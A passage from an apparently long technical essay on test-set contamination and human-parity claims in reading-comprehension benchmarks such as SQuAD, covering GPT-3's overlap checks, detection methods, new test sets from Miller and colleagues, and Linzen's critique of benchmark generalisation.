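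Human scores for each class would help separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty, but Lewis and colleagues did not test people. Suppose people scored 90 on the repeated questions in the invented test and 80 on those with new answers. That would suggest that about 10 points of System A's 24-point drop came from the new questions being harder, and that the other 14 could be due to its training.

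## Checking what a language model saw in pretraining

A researcher needs both the test and the training data to measure their overlap directly. For a language model pretrained on much of the web, outsiders usually have only the test. Most developers of leading models do not release their training data, as *Test of Time* (2025) notes, although some release the models themselves.

Stanford's split of SQuAD by article doesn't stop a language model from seeing the evaluation articles in pretraining, because all the articles are in Wikipedia. Anyone can also download the development questions and their answers. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people soon copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak when developers merge datasets or train one model on another's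 output.

Pretraining can also give a model a lot of practice at answering questions, even if it never sees the ones in a benchmark. In *CCQA*, Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) extracted about 130 million question-answer pairs, 55 million of them unique, from 13 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found little overlap with existing benchmarks.

### Passage, answer or paraphrase

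The effect of contamination depends on which part of a test item was in the pretraining data.

| In the pretraining data | Example from SQuAD | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The passage only | Wikipedia's paragraph on precipitation | The model may know the facts, but not which question the test asks or which words the key accepts |
| The question with its answer | "What causes precipitation to fall?" with "gravity" | The model can answer from memory and may reproduce mistakes in the key |
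| A paraphrase of either | A school worksheet that asks why rain falls | The model may know the answer, and a search for matching text will probably miss the source |

If a test passage was in the pretraining data, a model can answer questions about it using facts learned in pretraining instead of reading the passage the test supplies. The small Llama model, for example, answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions without any passage. This weakens a claim about reading ability, which has to hold for text whose contents the model does not already know.

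Paraphrases are the hardest form of contamination to control. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that reworded questions, fragments of solutions, forum discussions and machine-written examples can all remain in the training data after a developer deletes the original questions.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines contamination even more broadly, to include training on other items from the same distribution, such as one half of a benchmark when the other half is the test. By that definition every system fine-tuned on SQuAD is contaminated, so a narrower definition that covers only test material in the pretraining data is more useful for comparing models.

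### How OpenAI checked GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model trained largely on Common Crawl. OpenAI tried to delete benchmark text from the data before training. Its program searched for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test, then cut out that run and 200 characters around it. A bug made the program fail on long documents such as books, and OpenAI found the bug only after training, when retraining would have cost too much.

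So the researchers measured the overlap that remained. For the reading benchmarks, they flagged any test item that shared 13 consecutive words with a training document, then compared GPT-3's score on all items with its score on the unflagged ones. QuAC, like CoQA, consists of linked questions in a conversation.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Unflagged items | Score on all items | Score on unflagged items |
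|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 99% | 38 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 94% | 737 | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| DROP | 93% | 638 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| CoQA | 64% | 2,876 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| BoolQ | 60% | 1,315 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| RACE (high school) | 45% | 1,918 | 46.8 | 46.7 |

If memorised items had inflated the scores, GPT-3 should have done worse on the unflagged ones. On the last three benchmarks, the difference was small and in no consistent direction. On the first three, too few unflagged items were left for a good comparison. The standard error of the unflagged SQuAD score could be as large as 1.7 points, more than the 1.4-point drop. It could be larger still because questions about the same passage tend to be flagged together.

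Sampling error cannot easily explain the seven-point fall on DROP. Brown and colleagues suggest that the unflagged 7% of DROP questions were of a different sort. Results for another model show how unstable such comparisons are. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced Google's FLAN, repeated the analysis with FLAN's pretraining data and found only 61 unflagged DROP questions. FLAN scored 33.0 on those and 22.4 overall, a difference in the opposite direction. On SQuAD 2.0, FLAN scored 38.7 on the 106 unflagged questions and 41.3 overall.

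Brown and colleagues got stronger evidence by reading the matches. In every overlap they inspected for SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP, the training document contained the passage but not the questions and answers. They concluded that GPT-3 had gained only background information. This is good evidence that the matching pages did not reveal the answers, but the search could miss other pages that did. For example, "What causes precipitation to fall?" has only five words, so a web page that listed it with its answer, but without the passage, could not produce the 13-word match the search required.

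Brown and colleagues also used a smaller model as a control. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 scored three points lower on unflagged items. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. This suggests that the flagged items were just easier, but they could not prove it and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk. They reported no results for several language-modelling tests that were almost entirely in the training data.

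### Searching the training data

The 13-word search is an example of n-gram matching, which looks for shared runs of *n* consecutive words. It takes little enough computation to run on an enormous collection of text, and a long match is rarely a coincidence. But it flags quotations and stock phrases that don't reveal answers, and it misses text that has been reworded enough. For example, changing every thirteenth word of a passage leaves no run of 13 intact. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) makes the same criticism, and adds that two texts can share most of their words without sharing a long unbroken run.

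*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* measured how much such searches miss. The researchers used Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They took 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes, and converted each piece of text into numbers that represent its meaning. For each test item, they retrieved the pieces with the most similar numbers. They then used a language model to check whether each piece was a semantic duplicate, meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

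They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. Then they applied published decontamination methods, which developers use to remove test material, to the duplicates they had found:

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
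| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the methods tested, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The definition of a duplicate is broad, since it includes training examples that pose a more general problem than the test item. One MBPP exercise is to write a program that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of programming lessons will cover. Deleting all such material would make the test fairer, but it would also make the model worse at programming. Still, the figures show that a developer who reports removing test items has probably removed only near-verbatim copies.

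To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and then again with 500 of those replaced by reworded MuSR items. The search had found nothing like MuSR's stories in Olmo 3's data. The 500 replacements were four versions of each of 125 items, with the other 125 items kept out of training. After ten passes through the data, the second version of each model was ahead by these amounts:

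| Model | Lead on items with reworded copies in training | Lead on the other items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The researchers used MBPP to estimate the rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples. But they duplicated 125 items at once, so one training example in 20 was a MuSR story, a far higher concentration than a general training mix would have. The experiment shows that reworded items can raise scores considerably, but it doesn't show that they raised any released model's score by ten points.

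OpenAI's way of checking GPT-3 has a weakness, because training on some benchmark items can also raise scores on the others. In a separate experiment, training on exact copies of half of MuSR raised Olmo 3's score from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other half. An analyst who compared flagged with unflagged items would find a difference of 0.6 points and conclude that contamination hardly mattered, although it had added more than 21 points to both halves.

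Results on other benchmarks varied. Training on reworded copies of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles barely improved accuracy, and one way of rewording them lowered it by more than eight points. Training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model got better at programming rather than just at MBPP. One benchmark score stayed flat after training on MuSR, but this is weak evidence that nothing transferred, because Olmo 3 scores only slightly above chance on that benchmark.

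### Testing a model from outside

Researchers who cannot search the training data have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour.

One method is to give the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) hid an answer option or a word from questions in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and asked six models to fill the gap. It counted an item as memorised if the response contained at least half the words of the missing option, or exactly the missing word. On average, 72.5% of items met this standard, compared with about 5% for random guessing.

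Random guessing is too easy a baseline, though, because a model may be able to infer a hidden option without having seen the question. If a question asks for the largest planet and the visible options are Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune, anyone who knows some astronomy might guess that the fourth is Uranus. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest success rate on hidden options, 76.6%, but never reproduced a hidden question word exactly. The study interprets this as memory spread across many sources, but informed guessing would produce the same pattern. A better baseline would be the models' success rate on new questions in the same style. Failure to complete an item is also weak evidence that a model never saw it, since the model may remember the answer without being able to recite the question.

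A related method measures perplexity, which is low when a model predicts each next word of a text well. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) compared models' perplexity on benchmark passages with their perplexity on memorised text and on clean text. GPT-3 and three LLaMA models showed signs of having memorised the passages in SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and BoolQ, and the signs were stronger in the larger models. The researchers tested only the passages because they had no clean questions and answers for comparison. Their result agrees with OpenAI's but does not show whether the answers had leaked.

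Another test uses the order of a benchmark's items. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should find it no more probable than any other order. A researcher can compute the probability that the model assigns to the published order and to *m* random shuffles. If *k* of the shuffles score at least as high as the published order, the chance of so good a result without contamination is at most:

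$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If a model assigns a lower probability to each of 99 shuffles of a file than to its published order, *p* is 0.01. This test limits false alarms to a known rate, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, and it can detect only a file that stayed in order during training. It also fails if the published order is a logical one. SQuAD groups its questions by article and paragraph, so any competent model would assign the published order a higher probability than a complete shuffle, even if it had never seen the file. A fair version for SQuAD would shuffle whole articles.

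Another check is to compare a model's scores on items published before and after its training data ends. If it does much better on the earlier items, memorization is a likely reason. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive programming problems, used this idea to test six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. For each year, it averaged the models' scores on all problems from that year onwards. The averages changed gradually, without a sudden drop.

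Averaging in this way can hide a drop. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from each year from 2020 to 2025, and a model solves 60% of those from the first five years but only 40% of those from 2025. The averages from each starting year through 2025 are 56.7%, 56.0%, 55.0%, 53.3%, 50.0% and 40.0%, so the sudden 20-point drop looks like a gradual decline that ends with a 10-point drop. Separate scores for each year would show the full drop, but it might only mean that the later problems are harder. Memorisation spread evenly over the years would not produce a drop. The method does not work for SQuAD without new questions, because all current models came out years after it did.

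The last method is to rewrite the items and see whether the score falls. A fall suggests that the model depended on the original wording, provided the rewritten items are no harder. If the score doesn't fall, the result is much less informative, as *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) demonstrated with an experiment that controlled exposure.

Singh created 2,048 programming tasks with four options each. The right option depended on an arbitrary fact that the task didn't reveal, so a model that hadn't seen the fact could only guess. He fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest. For every task, one copy had therefore seen the fact and the other hadn't, so task difficulty can't explain a difference between scores with and without the fact.

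| Model and type of task | Accuracy without exposure | Gain, original tasks | Gain, reworded tasks | Gain, restructured tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The average gain was 6.3 points on both the original and the reworded tasks. Someone who tested these models by rewording the questions would have seen no drop in scores and might have concluded that the models were uncontaminated. The gains would not be the same size on SQuAD, where a model can usually find the answer in the passage and benefits less from remembering it.

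The experiment also shows that models do not always recall what they were trained on. The best accuracy was only 35.7%, even though training repeated each record 32 times. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work in which enough later training on fresh text reduced or even reversed the benefit of contamination. Finding a test item in the training data therefore does not prove that it raised the score.

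### RPC-Bench's argument that exposure does not explain its scores

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about computer-science papers. The questions come from peer reviews and the answers from the authors' replies, both published on the website OpenReview. Language models rewrote most of the questions. Annotators checked the questions and rewrote most of the answers. The test set has 2,787 questions about 200 papers. Other language models judge whether each response is correct and complete, and these judgments are combined into a score from 0 to 100. The best model, GPT-5, scored 68.2.

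Chen and colleagues accept that models may have trained on some of the papers, but argue that this does not explain the scores. Recalling isolated facts is not enough, they say, because many questions require evidence from several sections. They also reason that if memory were the main cause, newer models would always do better than older ones, which they do not:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
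|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 68.2 | GPT-5.2: 65.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 58.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 64.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 60.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 61.5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5: 59.2 | GLM-4.7: 53.0 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 56.3 | V3.2: 56.9 |

This argument fails if the earlier models had already trained on the papers, because a later model would then have no extra exposure that should raise its score. If memorization added ten points to every model's score in the table, the pattern of rises and falls would be the same.

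The paper's other safeguards are also weaker than they look. Chen and colleagues reserved papers from 2024 for the test, but the leading models they tested came out in 2025. Several of the test papers they name, such as Eureka and AnimateDiff, had circulated as preprints in 2023. The selection favoured papers with at least 50 citations, which other websites are especially likely to discuss. Rewriting the questions prevents exact matches, but the test items still paraphrase reviews and replies that remain online, and Singh's results suggest that paraphrasing offers little protection.

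Other results in the paper are better evidence. When Chen and colleagues supplied the papers as page images instead of text, GPT-5's score fell from 68.2 to 57.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.8 to 47.0. A model that answered entirely from memory would have scored about the same either way, so at least part of the score depends on reading the paper supplied. They also fine-tuned two small models on RPC-Bench's 45,651 training questions. The models' answers became much more concise, but their combined scores for correctness and completeness barely changed (from 32.7 to 32.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.3 to 35.2 for Qwen3 8B). Practice on similar questions evidently did not help these models find the right answers, though the experiment did not test the effect of prior exposure to the test papers.

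The evidence makes it unlikely that recall alone produced the scores, but it doesn't show how many points exposure during pretraining added. Asking the model the same questions without giving it the papers would provide a more direct estimate.

### Why early chat models trailed on SQuAD 2.0

Contamination does not guarantee high scores, since general language models did not immediately beat the older fine-tuned systems on SQuAD. Declerck and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT, given no examples, scored 20% below the best systems on SQuAD 2.0. At the time, those systems were 4.1 points above the human baseline on exact match (EM).

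GPT-3 showed a similar gap in 2020. Brown and colleagues tested it with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), one, or several (few-shot), without changing the model's parameters. Scores are F1, except for RACE, which uses accuracy.

| Benchmark | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| CoQA | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
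| DROP | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| QuAC | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE (high school) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

A few examples raised GPT-3's SQuAD score by 10.3 points. They could not have taught it much about reading, so most of the gain probably came from showing it what an answer should look like. If a chat model answers the precipitation question with "Precipitation falls because of gravity," the answer is right, but its EM is 0 and its F1 is only 0.33 because four of its five words are not in the reference answer. On an unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question, a model that explains why it can't be answered scores 0 unless the scoring program converts the explanation into an abstention.

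Huber and colleagues consider exact match too harsh for a model that has not been told the expected format, so they gave credit whenever the reference answer appeared as an unbroken run of words in the response. This rule accepts the sentence about gravity, but it would also accept "not guilty" when the answer is "guilty", and it rewards a model for listing several candidate answers. They limited response length partly to prevent such lists.

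Answer format doesn't explain the whole gap between GPT-3 and fine-tuned systems. RACE is multiple choice, so GPT-3 didn't have to phrase its own answers, yet it scored 46.8% against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system, and adding examples to the prompt hardly helped. GPT-3 was therefore poor at understanding school exam passages. On SQuAD, format and poor comprehension both lowered its score, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

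Fine-tuned systems, by contrast, had already learned SQuAD's conventions. Brown and colleagues argue that tests with one example or none are the fairest comparison with people, who usually get only brief instructions. Their argument is reasonable for crowdworkers new to the task, but less so for the researchers who had practised on SQuAD.

More capable models have largely closed the gap when the marking accepts differently worded answers. On the cleaned SQuAD 2.0 questions that Vendrow and colleagues tested in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed only 3 of 164. Developers now mostly report results on harder tests, so a low zero-shot score from 2022 or 2023 is little guide to current models. A near-perfect score today also doesn't prove that current models read better than the fine-tuned systems did, because the newer models were trained on years of additional web text, which may include SQuAD's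 public questions and answers.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's 2020 paper remains a useful example of disclosure. For more than 40 tests, it listed the match length, the number of flagged items, and the scores with and without them. Developers have since published other decontamination procedures, including those for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, in enough detail for other researchers to reproduce them, but readers can't tell from these descriptions what the filters missed.

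Outside researchers were able to search Olmo 3's training data, and they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in one of the fine-tuning datasets. The developers had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model, and they corrected the error. Outsiders can't run the same search on most other models, so the finding doesn't show that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than they are.

Evaluation reporting is generally sparse. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards*. Their reporting framework includes contamination, and the typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields they checked. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had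 reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

A single percentage of "contaminated" items is not enough to judge a claim of human parity. OpenAI flagged 94% of SQuAD 2.0 items for GPT-3, yet the matches it inspected contained no answers. A useful disclosure would count matching passages separately from matching questions and answers, state how close a match had to be, and give both the human and model scores on the unflagged items. Without the human score, an apparent change in the model's lead might only mean that the unflagged items are easier or harder for everyone.

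## Testing models and people on new text

Searching for leaked test questions is slow and often inconclusive. A more direct check is to write new questions, give them to finished models and to people, and compare the scores. In 2020, Miller and colleagues made four new tests for SQuAD, ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on them, and answered about 1,000 questions from each test themselves.

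### Four new tests

| Test | Source of the passages | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | The list of articles that SQuAD used | 48 | 7,938 |
| New York Times | Articles published in 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

Miller and colleagues reused SQuAD's instructions and pay, and chose passages to match the lengths of SQuAD's paragraphs, joining some short paragraphs from the Times. They recruited workers directly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk because the platform that Stanford had used no longer existed. Each worker handled at most five paragraphs at a time instead of a whole article, as for SQuAD.

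The systems were the programs that teams had uploaded to Stanford since 2016, run with their original settings. Their training data could not have included the new questions, which were still unpublished, but some systems' pretraining data may have included the passages.

### Three reasons for a change in score

A system's score on a new test can differ from its old score because its developers had adapted it to the old test, because the new questions are of a different kind, or because of chance. Miller and colleagues separate these with a simple identity. Let *S* be the original test and *S′* the new one, and let *D* and *D′* be the populations of possible questions that they sample. Written in terms of F1 scores, the fall is:

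$$F_S - F_{S'} = \underbrace{(F_S - F_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(F_D - F_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(F_{D'} - F_{S'})}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

Suppose a system scores 90 on the original test and 81 on the new one. It would average 88 over all questions of the original kind and 80 over all questions of the new kind. The 9-point drop consists of an adaptivity gap of 2 (90 − 88), a distribution gap of 8 (88 − 80) and a sampling gap of −1 (80 − 81).

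Researchers observe only the total, so they need tests that keep some of the terms small. Each test has about 8,000 to 10,000 questions, which keeps the sampling gap small. The 95% confidence intervals on the new Wikipedia test average ±0.6 points, though they are probably somewhat too narrow because about 165 questions come from each article. This test also samples nearly the same population as the original test, so a large fall in scores would suggest that developers had adapted their systems to the original. If there is no such fall, the larger falls on the other three tests must come mostly from the change of text.

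### Parity on Wikipedia, and only there

The table gives F1 scores for the people and a selection of systems. The people's SQuAD score is for the development set, and the systems' SQuAD scores are for the hidden test set.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
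| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| XLNet-123++ | 94.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 87.2 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader (ensemble) | 88.5 | 86.5 | 84.1 | 74.2 | 70.1 |
| Delphi (trained on six datasets) | 94.7 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |

On new Wikipedia text, XLNet performed as well as practised, highly educated readers. This is better evidence of parity than any score on the original SQuAD, because the people and the system took the same test, which neither had seen before. The population claim, uncertain in January 2018, was therefore well supported for the best systems of 2019.

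The systems no longer matched people on the other sources. The best system trained only on SQuAD trailed people by 2.1 points on the Times, 6.8 on Reddit and 4.9 on Amazon. Even the lowest-scoring of the three readers got 91.2 on Amazon, and the lower end of that reader's confidence interval, 89.6, was above every system's score. An ability claim for these systems would have been false, since people outscored them on three ordinary kinds of English prose.

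The systems' scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while people's fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. The best systems lost less than these averages, which include many weak systems from 2016 and 2017. SpanBERT, for instance, lost 9.9 points on Amazon. Systems that did better on SQuAD also did better on the new text, scoring about 1.0 point higher on the Times, 1.2 on Reddit and 1.4 on Amazon for each additional point on SQuAD. Four years of work on SQuAD had improved how systems handled other text, but had not closed the gap with people.

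The collection does not include the systems that Microsoft and Alibaba announced in January 2018, but it includes an ensemble called Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, whose SQuAD score of 88.5 F1 equals Microsoft's. That ensemble scored 70.1 on Amazon reviews, 22 points below people. If Microsoft's system performed similarly, as most systems with similar SQuAD scores did, Microsoft should have written "Wikipedia paragraph" instead of "document" in its announcement.

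### Had developers overused the test?

Miller and colleagues graphed systems' scores on new Wikipedia text against their old scores and found an almost perfectly straight line. If years of submissions to the same hidden test had inflated the old scores, the newest systems should have lost the most on the new text, and the line should have flattened at the top. The average difference was 1.5 points, and 95% of systems were within 2.7 points.

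XLNet lost 2.7 points on new Wikipedia text, while the weakest systems lost almost nothing, probably because the new answer key is a little less reliable, which lowers good readers' scores more than poor readers'. We might also see this pattern if the leading teams had adapted to the old test, but people had not adapted to it and they lost 2.7 points too. When the researchers inspected 1,894 questions on which the workers had disagreed, they removed 85 questions and discarded answers to another 444. Systems then scored 0.86 points higher on average.

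People also scored slightly lower on the new test than on the old one. This rules out the possibility that an easier test raised models' scores enough to hide an adaptivity gap.

Exact match (EM) fell by 4.6 points on new Wikipedia text, three times as much as F1. This could be another effect of annotators' habits, if the new workers chose different start and end points for answers than the 2016 workers did. A noisier answer key could also explain it.

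### Were the new questions harder?

New Wikipedia is a better baseline than SQuAD for this question, because its answer key was produced by the same process as those of the other three tests. From new Wikipedia to Amazon, people's scores fell by 0.3 points, SpanBERT's by 7.5 and BERT-Large's by 10.0. Unanswerable or badly marked questions would have lowered people's scores too, so the extra difficulty was specific to the systems. People scored 2.6 points higher on the Times than on new Wikipedia, while SpanBERT gained 0.1 and BERT-Large lost 0.2. The Times questions seem to have been easier for a good reader, but these systems did not benefit.

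The mix of questions could still have changed in a way that hurts systems more than people. For example, systems might be bad at questions with long descriptive answers, and reviews might prompt more of them. Miller and colleagues tested this by reweighting. In their illustration, half of SQuAD's answers are noun phrases, on which a system scores 100, and half are places, on which it scores 75, for an average of 87.5. If a new test has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the change of mix alone predicts:

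$$0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 75 = 82.5$$

Any fall below 82.5 needs another explanation. Systems lost 14.0 points on average on Reddit, but the change in answer types predicted a loss of only 2 to 3 points, and differences in sentence structure between the question and the passage predicted a loss of 1.9. Passage length explained little. Faulty questions also explained little, since removing them from the Amazon test left systems' scores almost unchanged.

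The researchers also labelled 192 questions from each test by the reasoning required, and here the tests did differ. Connecting the question's wording with the passage's required world knowledge in 8.3% of the SQuAD sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample. Questions that required several sentences made up 8.9% of the SQuAD sample and 16.7% of both the Times and Amazon samples. However, reweighting by these categories predicted almost none of the fall in scores.

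Two problems weaken that negative result. Only about 16 of the 192 SQuAD questions needed world knowledge, too few to measure a system's score on such questions accurately. Reweighting also assumes that a category of question is equally hard in every kind of text. For a system trained on encyclopedia articles, a question that needs world knowledge may be harder when it is about a blender review than when it is about a river, and reweighting would miss this. Miller and colleagues did find that systems' scores fell proportionally less on questions where the crowdworkers agreed on the answer, so subtle or ambiguous questions caused part of the drop. They could not explain why systems did so much better on newspapers than on reviews and forum posts.

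More varied training helped one system, Delphi, but several others with the same training improved little or not at all. Delphi's developers trained it on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. It scored higher than any other system on the Times, Reddit and Amazon, although it was slightly behind XLNet on SQuAD. It still trailed people by 4.2 points on Reddit and 4.4 on Amazon.

### XLNet's collapse on the Times

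XLNet, the top system on SQuAD, lost 10.7 points of F1 and about 40 points of EM on the Times. XLNet-123, a variant of the same model, lost only 2.2 points of F1. The researchers suspected unusual characters, such as the curly quotation marks in newspaper text, but converting these to plain ones did not help, and they could not explain the drop.

If XLNet stopped matching the answer key on 40% of the questions but lost only 10.7 points of F1, it kept roughly 73% of the credit on those questions. A system that picked the wrong person or place would have kept none. XLNet was apparently finding the right part of the passage but returning too much or too little of it, or returning it in a damaged form. This looks more like a fault in how the program produced its answers than a failure to understand the news.

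The same fault may have affected XLNet on Reddit and Amazon. Its confidence intervals there are about 1.1 points wide, compared with 1.3 or 1.4 for other systems with similar averages. Scores vary less when more answers get partial credit rather than all or nothing, so the narrow intervals suggest an unusual number of near misses. So on Amazon, the 10.4-point gap between XLNet and people is a poor measure of what the best systems could do, especially because XLNet-123++ trailed people by less than half as much.

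A user of XLNet would still have received the faulty answers, so the low scores are evidence against the product, but they are weaker evidence about how well the model reads. It is also risky to judge a type of model by a single entry, since two variants with nearly equal SQuAD scores were 8.4 points apart on the Times.

### Is the comparison fair?

The three researchers had presumably read newspapers, forum posts and product reviews for years, whereas the systems had been trained to answer questions only about Wikipedia articles. The experiment therefore does not show that people adapt better than the systems to unfamiliar text. To test that, researchers would need a kind of writing unfamiliar to both, such as the records of an obscure trade.

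But the systems had plenty of reading experience. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, estimates that BERT's pretraining text contained 3.3 billion words and XLNet's about 13 billion, while a person meets fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. The people also practiced for the task only on Wikipedia text, using 500 questions from SQuAD's training set. And the objection does not justify a claim about ability, because a company that says its system reads as well as people do is comparing it with people as they are, including everything they have learned from years of reading.

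Linzen thinks the usual comparison is unfair to the human annotators. A fine-tuned model may receive hundreds of thousands of examples produced by the same process as the test, while the annotators rely on their general command of the language. Linzen suggests, half seriously, an "entertaining though somewhat cruel experiment" in which people would get as much exposure to a dataset's quirks as models do. The 500 practice questions gave people a small amount of that exposure.

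Linzen's main argument is that a model can score well on a test set drawn from the same distribution as its training data by using regularities that have nothing to do with the task. A neural network has few built-in biases toward particular regularities, so it will use whichever ones predict the answers in the training set. When researchers split a dataset at random, those regularities will also hold, approximately, in the test set.

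Linzen's example comes from datasets in which a system must decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. Crowdworkers who had to write a contradiction often just added "not", so models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they saw a negation. That rule fails on "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", because the second follows from the first. Linzen also cites a version of BERT that did well on the test set of MNLI but was likely to answer that "the detective followed the suspect" implies "the suspect followed the detective". A random split cannot expose this mistake if the dataset seldom contains cases where word order matters.

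The results on Reddit and Amazon fit this account. The systems matched people where the regularities of SQuAD held and fell behind where some presumably did not. The results fit less well with Linzen's stronger claim that such evaluation encourages progress in a direction "at best orthogonal" to human-like generalisation. If that were true of SQuAD, higher scores on it should not have predicted higher scores on reviews, but they did, very reliably.

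Part of the disagreement is about goals. Linzen wants models that learn from as little text as a child does, and he observes that much of the progress on benchmarks came from larger pretraining collections. T5, a Google model pretrained on about 130 billion words, beat BERT by more than 20 points on SuperGLUE, in his view without any major new idea. His criticism is serious if the aim is to understand how people learn language. It matters less for a claim of human parity, which is only about how well a system reads.

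Linzen recommends benchmarks that have no training set. Developers could use other data to teach a model the form of the task, and experts would write test items to cover the abilities that matter. A model could then no longer raise its score by learning patterns specific to the test in advance.

### Larger models and models that only get a prompt

Language models can now attempt a reading test without fine-tuning, which brings them closer to what Linzen wanted. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with fine-tuning in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including RACE, DROP, NewsQA and all four of the 2020 tests.

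A good SQuAD model usually does better on other tests too, so the researchers needed a measure that separates robustness from general quality. They fitted a trend to the fully fine-tuned models, which gives the score *β*(*x*) that such a model would be expected to get on the other tests if it scored *x* on SQuAD. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds this expectation:

$$\text{effective robustness} = F_{\text{other}} - \beta(F_{\text{SQuAD}})$$

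If fine-tuned models that score 80 F1 on SQuAD average 55 on the other tests, then a prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and averages 62 on the other tests has an effective robustness of 7 points.

Prompted models were clearly more robust by this measure, whether the prompt contained a few worked examples or none. Most other differences had little effect. Fine-tuned models with different architectures all followed the same trend, larger versions of BERT and GPT-2 were not consistently more robust than smaller ones, and two training methods designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference. However, fine-tuning GPT models on 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of 16 improved their performance on SQuAD but made them less robust. This supports Linzen's argument, because training on the test's own distribution raised scores there more than elsewhere.

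However, a model can be robust and still read poorly, for example by scoring 40 on every test. The best fine-tuned model in the study beat the best prompted model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two were about equal on the other tests. Ranking them by SQuAD alone would have overstated the fine-tuned model's advantage on other material.

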